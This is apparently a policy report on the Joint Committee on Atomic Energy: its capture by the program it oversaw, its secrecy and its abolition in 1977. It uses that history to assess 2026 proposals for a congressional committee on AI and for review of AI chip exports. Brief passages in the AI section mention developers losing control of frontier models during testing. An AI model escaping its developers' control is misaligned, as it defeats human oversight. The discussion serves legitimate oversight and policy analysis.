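| NATO weapons, 1960 to 1962 | How to control American weapons at allied bases | To keep the weapons ready for quick use; Kennedy had begun a review | Inspection with borrowed experts, while an agreement with Italy awaited review | Kennedy issued an order on electronic locks, which the committee had recommended | Yes, though shipments to allies resumed before the order |
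| McCone confirmation, 1958 | Who would lead the AEC | To appoint McCone | The Senate's ordinary power to confirm | McCone promised to keep the committee informed and agreed to sell some stock | The committee's access improved; no evidence on safety |
| Ray reorganization, 1973 | How to organize the AEC's staff | To reorganize without the committee's consent | A customary say, with no legal force | Nothing; the reorganization stood | Safety research became more independent, but the committee did not bring this about |

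## How to tell when a strong committee has stopped checking

A committee can keep all its legal powers and still stop acting as a check. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the agency or industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture is hard to spot in a committee like the Joint Committee, which held many hearings, fought with officials and often got the AEC to change its plans. Critics argued that it had still stopped checking the AEC, because it shared the AEC's goals and helped make the decisions it should have judged, and because secrecy kept others from judging them.

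### A shared mission

In August 1957 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was in the middle of its long quarrel with Lewis Strauss over information. On August 24 it wrote to remind him that its members had worked on the floor and in both appropriations committees toward "obtaining and restoring necessary AEC funds". Members disliked how Strauss treated them, but they wanted his agency to have more money.

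Green and Rosenthal thought this common purpose mattered more than the committee's unusual structure. They saw the committee's essence as a "positive sense of mission", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. When members criticized the AEC, it was often for moving too slowly. Senator Albert Gore, who told John McCone that the reactor program had failed, had written a bill to spend $1 billion on advanced nuclear development by 1965, according to Time. Even when one of the committee's annual hearings exposed a split within the AEC, the argument was about speed. Strauss and another commissioner, Thomas Murray, openly disagreed about whether the United States was falling behind other countries in atomic power, Time reported.

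Safety had few advocates inside the AEC. According to a regulatory history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to developing weapons and promoting nuclear power rather than to regulation. A committee with different priorities could have corrected this imbalance. The Joint Committee did so after the Fermi reactor dispute, but it more often pushed for expansion.

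Members also had local reasons to want the program to grow. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile account of the committee, argues that members cared less about party than about steering AEC money to their own states and districts. The committee's membership in October 1974 partly supports this. Seven of the eighteen members came from Washington, Idaho, New Mexico, Nevada and Tennessee, which all had large atomic sites. If Congress had spread the seats evenly among its members, those five states would have had one or two. Green and Rosenthal, however, argued that the committee's regional balance kept any one bloc from dominating, and that geography seldom divided members. But members may have had little to fight about if the budget was growing and most of them got a share.

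Senator Stuart Symington complained about the committee's closeness to the Navy. After joining the committee in 1971, he was disturbed by what a 1973 *New York Times* story called Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover's "most unbelievable influence" over it. Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which spent billions of dollars building reactors for submarines and ships. The committee's staff also seemed to be allied with officers who wanted more nuclear submarines.

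The committee backed Rickover against admirals who opposed the first nuclear submarine, and the submarine worked. Backing a capable officer against his superiors can be a form of oversight. But once a committee depends on one official for both its information and its successes, it has little reason to ask whether his next program is worth the money.

The best reply to the charge of a shared mission is that people who want a technology to succeed also have a reason to prevent accidents, and often know enough to ask good questions. The committee's hearings on radioactive fallout support this. *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man*, the published record of one set of hearings, runs to 2,216 pages. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield held four more days of public hearings in May 1959, as public concern grew.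 Few ordinary committees could have questioned scientists about radiation at such length.

The committee was weaker at pursuing what critics told it. Elizabeth Hogan, a witness at hearings on reactor licensing in 1967, wrote to the committee afterward. The committee forwarded her letter to the AEC's chairman and asked for his agency's comments, according to a letter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files. This at least made the AEC respond, but an independent expert would have judged the criticism better than the agency responsible for licensing.

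Long service could also lead a supporter to change course. In February 1976 Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, invited four engineers to testify. All four had left their jobs over safety, three recently from General Electric and one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, called Pastore the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades, but thought he had become worried. Nader campaigned against nuclear power, so his praise for the invitation carries some weight. But by then Pastore was in his last year in the Senate, and Congress had already broken up the AEC.

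### Blurred responsibility

Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that members and commissioners had only a blurred idea of who decided what. He added that they sometimes could not agree on which questions were policy and which were administration. He said only that he "sometimes" felt this way, but he sat on the committee and supported nuclear power, so he had little reason to invent the problem.

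*Government of the Atom: The Integration of Powers* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963) centers on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's role in executive decisions, an arrangement that Green and Rosenthal's 1961 report had called a "fusion". Normally an agency makes a decision and a committee judges it. The Joint Committee insisted on hearing about matters while they were pending, and then took a continuous part in deciding them. It got most of its influence this way, and less through legislation. Green and Rosenthal called the result a "legislative-administrative hybrid", in which the executive's claim to keep its deliberations private had almost no meaning.

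Like the committee's waiting periods, this made it hard to know whom to blame for a failure, and the committee could not investigate a failure without also investigating itself.

Some people worked for both the committee and the AEC. James Ramey, who credited the committee with so much in his recollections of the NATO dispute, was an AEC lawyer before becoming the committee's executive director in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him to the AEC in 1962, and he served there until 1973. POWER quotes a 1974 newspaper article that called him the most influential commissioner of the past decade. His experience was useful, but as a commissioner he carried out policies he had helped the committee develop, and his former colleagues were supposed to judge the results.

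The defense of taking part early is that it gives a committee leverage, as it probably did with the locks on NATO weapons. The executive could also have resisted. H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, attributed the committee's success to the executive's "inability or the unwillingness" to assert a rival claim. On this view, presidents allowed legislative and executive powers to merge.

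Hosmer's remedy was to settle the division by law, which would keep most of this leverage. A statute could let members see and comment on a pending decision but require a named official to make it and sign a statement of reasons. The committee could then press as hard as it liked without sharing responsibility for the decision.

### Secrecy that shuts others out

Other legislators and the public often knew too little to make up for a committee that was too close to its agency. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power*, a 1982 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that many basic decisions about atomic energy were made in private and that the public heard about them afterwards. According to Green and Rosenthal, relatively few members of Congress knew much about the program or had a strong interest in it, which helps explain why a united committee almost always won.

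The committee rejected the charge of secrecy. Its 1974 report on Symington's bill, which it voted for unanimously, listed years of public hearings and publications on subjects from the environmental effects of power plants to the breeder reactor. That record is a fair defense of the committee's work on civilian power, about which a determined outsider could learn a great deal, but not of its work on weapons.

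Besides requiring a yearly report, the bill usefully required members to present it in a setting that allowed "clarification and discussion" by each chamber. Other members might not read a written report, but at a presentation they can ask why something is missing. Congress abolished the committee less than three years later, so the requirement had little time to make a difference.

The committee's unanimity also limited what outsiders could learn. Hosmer explained in January 1960 that members tried to write reports everyone could accept, and published separate views only when they disagreed about something fundamental. Bipartisan reports gave the committee much of its strength, since neither a president nor a rival committee could easily dismiss them as partisan. But the reports also left out the arguments that other members of Congress needed to form their own views, so readers could not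 tell whether the committee had considered a serious objection or had never heard one.

### Measuring the change in nuclear politics

*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, a 1991 article by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, uses counts to study how this closed system broke down. It treats civilian nuclear power as a subsystem, a small group of officials, legislators and companies who run one area of policy while almost everyone else leaves them alone. Such a group needs the public to have a favorable image of its subject, and it needs control over the venue, the place where the government makes decisions. For atomic energy in Congress, the venue was the Joint Committee.

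To measure nuclear power's public image, Baumgartner and Jones used the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazine articles. They coded each title on nuclear power by whether an industry leader would have been pleased or unhappy to see it. To measure the venue, they used summaries of congressional hearings, recording which committee held each hearing and whether its topic was favorable to the industry or critical of it. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson explain that the project grew to cover nine issues, including pesticides and smoking.

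The titles of magazine articles about nuclear power were mostly favorable until the late 1960s, when critical titles began to outnumber favorable ones. Congressional hearings on it then became more frequent and more critical, and many took place in committees with no history of promoting the industry. These changes came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the decline of nuclear power in the United States.

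Baumgartner and Jones called the result "subsystem collapse". Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* reproduces a definition of the term as a change in organization that lets in "interests not generally supportive of the involved industry". In an outline of the book that followed, Baumgartner added that every policy has competing images but the public tends to notice only one at a time. That would explain why the committee's enthusiasm attracted so little criticism in the 1950s and so much in the 1970s, although its views had changed much less than the public's.

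The law sent every bill primarily about atomic energy to the Joint Committee, but rival committees could still enter the field by holding hearings, which don't require a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, argue that ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new subjects and to push reluctant rivals into acting. King (1994) studied the House Commerce Committee's hearings from 1947 to 1990 and found that committees gain jurisdiction mainly through precedents about which committee receives which bills, and less through formal rule changes. The Joint Committee was partly an exception, since formal changes in 1974 and 1977 took away much of its jurisdiction.

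These studies suggest that Congress can correct a biased committee by moving its subject to other committees. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) makes this argument about committees in general. The correction was slow for nuclear power, as press coverage turned against it in the late 1960s but the Joint Committee survived until 1977. Exclusive jurisdiction probably lengthened the delay, because critics had to build support in other committees before they could change the law.

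The data are limited because it is hard to infer an article's argument from its title, and the number of hearings measures attention, not whether anyone became safer. Published hearings also leave out closed sessions, where the committee did much of its work on weapons. The order of events does not prove that critical coverage or new committees caused the industry's decline, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

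### How the Joint Committee ended

Disputes over reactor safety came first. In 1972 the AEC held long public hearings in Bethesda, Maryland, on whether its safety rules were adequate. One of its main opponents was Daniel Ford, who was in his twenties and had studied economics, not science. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, a profile of Ford, describes him as a leader of the movement to make the country reconsider its growing commitment to nuclear power. At the hearings, he did some of the work that the committee with the strongest right to information in Congress had left undone.

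In the early 1970s, doubts also arose within the committee. Some members wanted to make it a joint committee on energy in general, while others resisted. According to a 1975 memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the dispute weakened the committee's commitment to nuclear power.

The Joint Committee had spent 28 years building a relationship with the AEC when President Ford signed a law in October 1974 that abolished the agency and separated its conflicting roles. Congress gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons work to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

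The Joint Committee was also losing control over nuclear matters. Earlier in 1974, a House panel under Representative Richard Bolling had proposed taking jurisdiction over civilian nuclear power away from it. The House did not go that far, but in October it gave the Interior Committee the right to review non-military nuclear programs.

In December 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, published *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page study of the Joint Committee. It called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Common Cause chose its words for effect, but Symington, a member of the committee, had been making the same complaint for several years.

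A month later the Democratic majority in the House stripped the Joint Committee of its power there. The statute that created the committee did not prevent this, because each chamber makes its own rules and decides where to send its bills. According to a *New York Times* story of January 5, 1977, liberals wanted to slow the development of nuclear energy and give more weight to public health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons. The Senate passed a bill to abolish the committee on March 31. The House passed an amended version on August 5, which the Senate accepted the same day, and it became law on September 20. Congress divided the committee's files among its successors and allowed for copies of files that concerned more than one of them.

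Many of the members who abolished the committee wanted a different nuclear policy, and removing the committee helped them get it, so they were not neutral judges of how well it worked. If they had wanted more reactors, they might have tolerated the same closeness and secrecy. The committee's abolition is therefore better evidence that it had lost touch with the rest of Congress than that a joint committee can't oversee an agency.

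### Did oversight improve afterwards?

No study directly compares the quality of nuclear oversight before and after 1977. Congress separated regulation from promotion less than three years before it abolished the committee, so any improvement in safety could be due to the new regulator rather than the abolition. The accident at Three Mile Island, eighteen months after the abolition, is weak evidence about the new committees, because the AEC approved the plant's construction while the Joint Committee still existed.

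Congress plainly gained more places where critics could be heard, but it is less certain that it learned more. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) coded nearly 22,000 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 for the quality of information they produced. "Good" information declined rapidly on some subjects and changed much less on others. MacDonald (2023) found that from the late 1980s one committee's hearings spent much less time on what agencies were doing and more on the policies themselves. Neither finding is specifically about nuclear power, but both are reasons to doubt that spreading a subject among ordinary committees guarantees good oversight.

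Enthusiasm for nuclear power has also returned without a joint committee. E&E News' *NRC members face House oversight hearing* reports that legislators and industry groups have complained for years that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too slow. The Republican chairs who called the hearing wanted the commission's procedures to be "efficient, predictable, and supportive of American energy dominance". Gore made much the same complaint when he attacked the AEC's reactor program.

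Disagreement is now easier to see, however. E&E News' *Takeaways from the House's big nuclear hearing* reports that Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, warned that his party could oppose future nuclear bills because of turmoil at the regulator. Outsiders who read about that dispute at least learn that there is something to investigate. The Joint Committee usually settled its differences before it reported, which would probably have kept much of the dispute private.

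### Warning signs and safeguards

A legislature can look for signs of capture without knowing anyone's motives. A clerk could count most of these signs each year, though each one can also have an innocent cause.

Witness lists are a good place to start. *Subsystem Contexts and Policy Information* analyzed opening statements and testimony from hearings on tobacco, biotechnology and climate change. When an issue offered benefits that united a committee's members, committees inclined toward consensus used hearings to collect testimony that supported their existing bias. Those conditions were much like the Joint Committee's, although the paper did not cover atomic energy.

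Counting the witnesses who argued against what the committee's leaders wanted, over a year of hearings, is a better measure than counting witnesses by employer. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Nuclear Permitting Reform* lists four witnesses for a June 2026 hearing on nuclear licensing: the leaders of two nuclear industry groups, the head of the energy group ClearPath, and Kathryn Huff, a university professor who had previously run the Energy Department's nuclear energy office. A count by employer would record Huff as an independent academic, but it wouldn't show whether any of the four opposed the bills.

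Whether a committee's complaints push an agency to do more or to be more careful is just as telling, and people tend to overlook it. If nearly every complaint over several years is about delay, the committee may be acting as the program's sponsor. Sorting the Joint Committee's clashes with Strauss at the AEC this way would have made it look less like a fierce overseer than simply counting them would have.

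Committee members' later careers can be informative too. According to POWER, Holifield became a lobbyist for General Electric, a reactor builder, after he left Congress. He had supported nuclear power from the beginning, so the job doesn't show that he favored the company while in office.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no dissents in the committee's reports | Members settled real differences by compromise | Require each report to state the strongest objection that members heard |
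| A rising share of closed hearings | The committee took up more weapons work | Publish the reason for each closed hearing, and release a summary by a fixed date |
| Few witnesses who oppose the committee's leaders | Few critics have the expertise | Let the minority choose a share of the witnesses, and pay for independent technical reviews |
| Complaints mostly about delay | The agency really is slow | Give safety and promotion to different committees |
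| Many members from places that depend on the program | Those members know the subject and their voters face the risks | Limit their number, and publish program spending by state and district |
| Staff or members who move to the agency or industry | Few people have the skills | Set a waiting period, and hire some staff from outside the field |
| One official with unusual influence over members | The official is unusually capable | Have auditors review that official's programs |
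| Nobody can say who made a decision | The committee and agency worked on it together | Require a named official to sign each decision, with reasons |
| Critics take their case to courts, the press or other committees | They lost a fair argument | Let other committees hold hearings on the subject, and make the committee expire unless Congress renews it |

Some of these safeguards would weaken the committee. Published objections would make its reports easier to attack, and rotating members to loosen local ties would lose expertise. Legislators who want to keep long service could stagger members' terms so that a few new people join every two years while most of the experienced members stay.

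No single sign proves much. A new committee may have few dissents because its members are still learning, and a committee dealing with an urgent weapons program will hold more closed meetings. Several signs that worsen together over a few years are stronger evidence that a committee has stopped checking. Someone outside the committee, such as the legislature's auditors, should track these signs, because members who share the agency's goals are likely to see them as proof that things are going well.

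## Proposals for a congressional committee on AI

By early December 2026, five Democratic senators had called for a new congressional committee on AI. Their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, so Congress could act on one of these plans within months. The senators broadly agree that Congress is moving too slowly, but disagree about whether the House should take part. They have given few details about the committee's powers.

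### A select committee in the Senate

Three of the five proposals are for a select committee made up only of senators. Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the first request. His office said he wanted a bipartisan committee that would hold hearings on national security and also examine jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and AI's demand for energy. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request to the Senate's leaders on September 28, in a news release that Targeted News Service distributed. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he thinks Congress needs an institution dedicated to AI because the technology is changing faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures.

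John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again on November 19, in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Hickenlooper (2026) asked them to consider a select committee with "power and resources" that would complement the existing committees. He did not specify its jurisdiction, or whether it could report bills, be guaranteed information, control spending or review decisions in advance. He said it would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. A committee with that purpose may have trouble recruiting Republicans, and the Joint Committee's reports were influential largely because both parties supported them.

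The Senate can create such a committee by its own resolution, as it did for intelligence. Opponents could filibuster the resolution, and supporters would then need 60 votes to end debate. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. A right to information would still require a separate law.

### A joint committee of both chambers

Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper by proposing a bipartisan joint committee. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that the committee would draft legislation and hear from a range of experts, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. Van Hollen did not specify whether the joint committee could report its own bills or would have to send drafts to other committees. The choice would matter because most joint committees can only study and advise.

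The plan would also strengthen the standing committees' oversight of AI and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding that office. Its experts would work for Congress, whereas the Joint Committee had to borrow some of its experts from the agency it was overseeing. The office could also help every committee, whether or not Congress creates a new one.

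Van Hollen lost the leadership election to Schumer in a secret ballot on December 1 (MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, counts 12 votes for Van Hollen. The result makes a new committee less likely, because Schumer will have the most influence over what the Senate votes on and he has another plan. His spokesperson told Giella that he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on comprehensive AI legislation. But a joint committee is still possible, and both men said after the vote that they were ready to work together (ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)).

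Six days after the vote, Elissa Slotkin, who had supported Van Hollen, proposed a committee modeled on the Joint Committee. The Joint Committee had a right to information, a hold on spending and waiting periods, but Slotkin's announcement did not specify any of these.

Slotkin also told Popli that she wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China. Yet the Joint Committee, her template for a new committee, spent much of its life pressing the AEC to build more and faster. Copying the 1946 law would not determine a new committee's attitude to AI, which would depend on its members. The 1946 formula would give Democrats ten of the eighteen seats in the next Congress, and a motion would need ten votes, so one Democrat who opposed a pause could block it unless a Republican supported it.

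### A narrower joint committee, and a House caucus

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants a joint select committee with a narrower focus on automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Center considers the threat from such automation significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

The same think tank once called the Joint Committee's history "catastrophic", but that criticism is compatible with supporting a select committee. Congress could let a select committee expire once it had written a law, before its members spent decades growing close to an agency.

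Representatives George Whitesides (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas or report bills. It could still help a proposal for a joint committee, which would need supporters in the House, preferably from both parties.

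### Baird's alternative: a commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, thinks Congress needs expert help before it writes the main AI law. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. Baird also wants some immediate steps, such as independent reviewers working inside AI companies.

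The commission would answer four questions:

1. What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it have or need?
2. What are the responsibilities of the companies that build and use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

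Baird's main precedents concern intelligence. After the Cold War, a commission proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies toward new threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, produced a plan in only six months for agencies to share more information. Agencies began to adopt it, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its recommendations. Baird is describing her own organization's success, so her account deserves some caution, but it suggests that such speed is achievable.

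The 9/11 Commission is a less encouraging precedent for changing Congress itself, since Congress adopted neither of its plans for intelligence oversight. An AI commission could avoid some of that difficulty by focusing on the executive branch and AI companies. It would have less power than a committee because it could not report a bill or continue oversight after its work ended.

Baird published the proposal in October and hoped Congress would be ready to regulate by spring. If the new Congress created the commission in January, its first report would arrive in July. Legislators who expect dangerous systems within months may think July is too late, though a new committee would also need time to hire staff and learn the subject.

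### The dispute over jurisdiction

By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, objected to moving work away from the standing committees. Some incoming Democratic chairs worried about disruption, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted specifics.

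Cruz's objection has some merit, even though chairs have an interest in keeping their jurisdiction. A committee that already oversees banks or hospitals knows more about how those institutions use AI than a new committee would. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the task force endorsed regulation by sector. Under that approach, the existing committees are the natural overseers.

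Regulation by sector works less well for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One model may write software, answer medical questions and help someone break into a computer network. If its developer loses control of it during testing, the accident may not fall within any sector. This is the strongest reason to give somebody in Congress responsibility for the model itself as well as for its uses.

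Hickenlooper and Van Hollen try to reassure the chairs by keeping the standing committees involved. But a committee that only complements the others would lack the Joint Committee's exclusive jurisdiction. It would also add another overseer to the many that already exist, and the survey evidence on federal agencies gives some reason to avoid that.

As a compromise, Congress could give the new committee sole jurisdiction over a few subjects, such as testing frontier models, automated AI research and serious accidents in AI laboratories. Other committees would keep jurisdiction over AI in banking, medicine and schools, much as the intelligence committees share most of their subject with other committees. Automated AI research, the subject of the Center for American Progress's proposal, would fit this approach well because it is new and no chair has a long-standing claim to it. Gallego's list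 of subjects would be much harder to separate from other committees' work.

The incoming chairs are concerned about disruption partly because Schumer wants legislation ready in January, and a new committee would have no staff or drafts by then. The Senate could let standing committees finish the bills they have already prepared while the new committee begins with oversight. From a fixed date, the Senate could send new bills on the new committee's subjects to that committee.

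Committee seats also matter to senators' careers. MPR News reports that some senators withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership posts, and that some Democrats were frustrated by the lack of chances to advance. A new committee would create desirable seats for junior members but disadvantage senior ones. Career interests, as well as AI safety, will therefore affect the dispute.

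Wyden's request is the easiest to meet and should come first. A sponsor could publish a draft resolution that lists the bills the committee would receive, the agencies that must inform it and the date the committee would expire. Congress left several questions about the Joint Committee open in 1946, but few other committees then had much jurisdiction to lose. Chairs who are asked to give up some of their jurisdiction over AI will probably assume the worst about any power left undefined.

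### The case against closed sessions

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, are more worried about how senators learn about AI than about which committee they sit on. Schumer invited technology executives to nine private "AI Insight Forums" he held for senators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that the public and the press could not watch, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They had objected in a June 2023 letter, written with the youth group Encode Justice, that asked Schumer to publish the materials and open later meetings.

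The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended actions for the existing committees and set a spending goal of $32 billion by 2026, according to Connecticut Public (2024). Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the report contained little about limits on AI. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data then failed, despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed to the failure, because the public never learned enough to press for the bills.

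Nobody can tell from one episode whether secrecy was decisive, since bills often fail after public hearings too. The missing record is a stronger complaint, because if an executive assured senators in 2023 that a danger was remote, a reporter can't now look up the statement and compare it with what happened. Executives who expect their statements to be published also have more reason to be careful about what they promise.

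Some sessions would still have to be closed, because a public hearing on how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, held public hearings and kept an open record. An AI committee could do the same by default, and require a company that wants a closed session to explain what harm publication would cause. Embarrassment or a fall in the share price should not count as harm. The committee should also refuse information that a company offers only if members keep it confidential, as Senator Anderson did when the AEC offered the Fermi reactor report on those terms.

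### How well the atomic analogy fits

Slotkin told Popli that AI is a new technology "just like it was with nuclear power". AI does share the three traits that Green and Rosenthal thought made unusual oversight of atomic energy necessary: it is secret, technical and urgent. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), that lawmakers lacked "meaningful insight into what these models can do" and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. One signatory, Common Cause, had campaigned against the Joint Committee fifty years earlier for being too close to the nuclear industry.

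In 1946 the government owned the plants and the AEC ran them, so a law requiring that one agency to share information gave the Joint Committee most of what it needed. But private companies build frontier AI, and their disclosures to the government are largely voluntary, so a federal official may not know what a company's newest model can do.

No single agency runs federal AI policy either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* calls it a crucial hub for technical expertise, but Baird notes that its parent body writes voluntary standards and is not a regulator. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy steers the administration's AI Action Plan. The *Washington Examiner* reported that on October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a separate AI task force under Jay Clayton,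 the director of national intelligence. Officials can therefore easily avoid a committee's questions by saying that another body is responsible.

AI companies can also influence legislators through campaign money, which the AEC could not do. Newsweek reports that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, said on X that technology executives fund politicians and write the rules for their own industry. Massie doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it". The Joint Committee grew close to the AEC even without campaign money from it, so an AI committee would need stronger protection against capture.

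The civilian reactors of the 1950s are a better comparison for frontier AI than the weapons program of 1946. Private companies built reactors such as Fermi, but they needed the AEC's permission, so the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could influence them through the agency. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hickenlooper wants to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Airplanes are the more useful comparison because private companies build them and a federal agency certifies them. A committee can hold a certifying agency to account, but frontier AI has no such agency yet.

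### Which atomic powers would work now

The power to report bills would work immediately because it depends only on the two chambers. The committee could also use it to report a bill creating the missing agency.

A right to information would work for whatever the government already knows, such as the Commerce Department's evaluations and the military's purchases of AI. Earlier this year, Giella reports, Schumer called on the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models. A law could make such briefings a standing duty. It should cover AI as a subject rather than particular offices, as the 1954 Act did for the Defense Department's atomic work, because a president can dissolve a task force or move its staff. The White House office would be the hardest to get information from, because its director advises the president and could refuse to answer for the same reason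 Lewis Strauss did.

The committee could subpoena companies for information that only they have, but it would first have to know what to ask for. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to report dangerous abilities and serious accidents to a federal agency, which would have to pass the reports on to the committee. The agency would also need inspectors. Members of the Joint Committee inspected American government weapons at NATO bases, but legislators have no comparable claim to inspect a private laboratory.

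Control over spending would give the committee power over the government's own AI programs. The committee could use a yearly authorization to insist on more money for testing, or refuse to authorize a military system. This power would have little direct effect on a company that pays for its research with private investment, because the company doesn't need money from Congress to train a model, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to build a reactor. Congress could still forbid agencies to buy models from developers who refuse outside testing, but that would only influence companies that value government contracts.

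Of the committee's possible powers, advance review would apply to the fewest decisions, because a company can generally release a model without government approval. Chip exports are an exception, since they can require a government decision that the committee could review first. Before it could review model releases in the same way, Congress would have to give an agency the power to approve or stop them. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether the law allowed a federally mandated pause across the industry.

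Most of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's powers would therefore depend, for an AI committee, on a law that Congress has not yet passed. McMahon's Special Committee of 1945 may be a better model for the first step. That temporary Senate committee could write legislation, and Truman signed the law creating both the AEC and the permanent Joint Committee a little over nine months after the Senate set up the Special Committee. A Senate select committee on AI could follow the same course if the Senate let it report bills. Without that power, it would be more like Baird's commission, but with fewer experts.

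The table compares the proposals. "Not specified" means the sponsor's announcement, or the press account of it, does not mention the power. Other entries give the proposed terms or what the proposal's form would require. Under *Chadha*, none of these bodies could lawfully have a veto, so the last column covers only a right to review decisions before they take effect.

| Proposal | Form | Jurisdiction | Power to report bills | Right to information | Hold on spending | Advance review |
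|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and Luján | Senate select committee | AI in general; Gallego lists many subjects | Only if the Senate grants it | Would need a separate law | Only if the Senate gives it authorization bills | Would need a separate law |
| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Not specified, but would complement other committees | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
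| Van Hollen | Joint committee | AI, alongside stronger standing committees | Would develop legislation; power to report it not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Slotkin | Joint committee | AI safety and the AI industry | Yes, if "full power to pass laws" means reporting bills | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee | Automated AI research and development | Only if both chambers grant it | Would need a law | Only if it can report authorization bills | Would need a law |
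| Baird | Commission of legislators, former officials, companies and experts | Government's role, companies' duties, information sharing and alliances | No, advice only | Not specified | No, advice only | No, advice only |

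## Proposals to give legislators an advance say over AI decisions

Companies can generally release AI models without government approval, so legislators have few AI decisions to review in advance. The main ones are which chips companies may sell to China and which AI systems the armed forces buy. The most detailed proposal concerns chip sales.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act, under which such sales would go to Congress first. The bill would cover chips at least as capable as Nvidia's weaker H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's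 *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast compared the bill to the review of arms sales.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would apply whenever the Commerce Department planned to license a covered AI chip for export to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Maduro. It would also cover buyers whose parent company is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid review by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The bill would bar Commerce from issuing general licenses, which approve many sales at once and would leave Congress no specific sale to examine.

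Commerce would have to send each license application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would learn who was buying the chips, how many, and on what conditions. Commerce would also have to certify that the chips would not help a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, that American buyers would still have enough chips, and that the United States would keep its lead in total computing power.

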